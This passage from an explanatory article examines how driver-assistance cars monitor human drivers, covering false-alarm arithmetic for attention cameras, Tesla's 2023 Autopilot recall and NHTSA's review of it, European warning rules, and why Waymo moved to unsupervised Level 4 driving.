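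The system in the San Antonio crash made the opposite error by rating the driver attentive despite his repeated glances at a screen. A monitor more sensitive to short glances would catch more cases like this, but it would also warn drivers who were only checking their speed. A camera also cannot record what the driver expects the car to do, only where the driver's eyes point.

Suppose a driver is inattentive for 5% of ten-second stretches, and a monitor detects 90% of these stretches but also reacts to 5% of attentive ones. Only about 49% of its warnings will be justified. If the driver is inattentive for just 1% of stretches, the figure falls to about 15%, so the most careful drivers will have the most reason to find the system irritating.

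Waymo uses people to check its automatic monitor. When the camera system flags an operator as drowsy, several remote raters judge the video independently. Other raters check on operators periodically. Raters cannot tell which videos the system has flagged, so the flag cannot bias them. The raters are also monitoring for rare events, and mixing flagged videos with routine ones should help them by making drowsy faces more common.

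### The Tesla recall and the rules

The largest attempt to improve supervision by changing how the car monitors its driver is Tesla's recall of December 2023. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the five parts of the remedy. Tesla made the warnings larger and checked drivers more closely just after they turned Autopilot on, and again when the car approached traffic lights or stop signs off the motorway. It also introduced a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings, and offered a simpler way to turn Autopilot on and off to reduce confusion about whether the car was steering.

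By January 2026 the remedy had reached 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). It is less clear whether the remedy worked. By May 2024 NHTSA had identified 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, and in nine of them the front of the car hit something in its path. In at least one of the conditions it tested, the agency's test centre found no difference in when the warnings began. Owners also had to choose the simpler controls in a menu and could switch them off again.

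The 20 crashes alone don't show that the remedy failed. It halved the number if the same cars would have had 40 crashes without it, and did nothing if they would have had 20. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, which is needed to tell these cases apart.

Regulators have mostly specified what a car must detect and when it must warn the driver, rather than how well drivers must perform. Carsten and colleagues described the European rules in May 2023. A United Nations regulation required a car with assisted steering to show a warning after the driver's hands had been off the wheel for 15 seconds, sound one after 30 and switch off the steering assistance after 60. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels more than a mile in 60 seconds. A task force was considering whether to allow hands-free systems, which were already legal in North America.

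European Union law also provides for warnings about drowsiness and distraction. The drowsiness warning, as Carsten and colleagues describe it, counts how often the car strays from the centre of its lane, which is a reasonable sign of a tired driver in an ordinary car. When automation is steering, the count mainly measures how well the car keeps its lane, and the driver could be asleep without affecting it. The distraction warning can avoid this problem by using a camera, but Carsten and colleagues doubted that the monitors of the time could detect inattention reliably. In the United States, the NTSB was still asking for federal standards in March 2026.

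### Designs that need fewer rescues

Some designs keep the driver involved instead of checking for inattention afterwards. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) compared drivers accustomed to systems that switch off when the driver steers with drivers accustomed to systems that share the steering. The second group was more willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in a difficult situation. The design is not necessarily the cause, because people who like to steer may have chosen cars that share the steering.

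Automatic emergency braking reverses the roles of driver and machine in partial automation. The person drives, so they have a constant reason to watch the road, while the machine monitors for the rare event. Mueller and colleagues note that it prevents some types of crash but warn against assuming that partial automation does the same. A machine does not become inattentive during a long watch, but it can still miss a target, as the limits of Ford's braking system at motorway speeds show.

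Waymo dropped the supervising driver from its plans and turned to Level 4 automation. In its early trial, every employee was clearly inattentive at some point, and some fell asleep at the wheel for extended periods. Favaro and colleagues cite this as one reason for the change. Waymo sells rides in Level 4 cars and so has an interest in the argument, but it made the decision after seeing its own employees fail to stay attentive.

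To match a car whose supervisor catches 99 failures in 100, a car without a supervisor would have to be 100 times as reliable. If the supervised car fails once in 10,000 miles, for example, the unsupervised one could fail only once in a million. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, a company would need to drive about three million miles without a failure, and it would have to start again after any software change that might affect the result.
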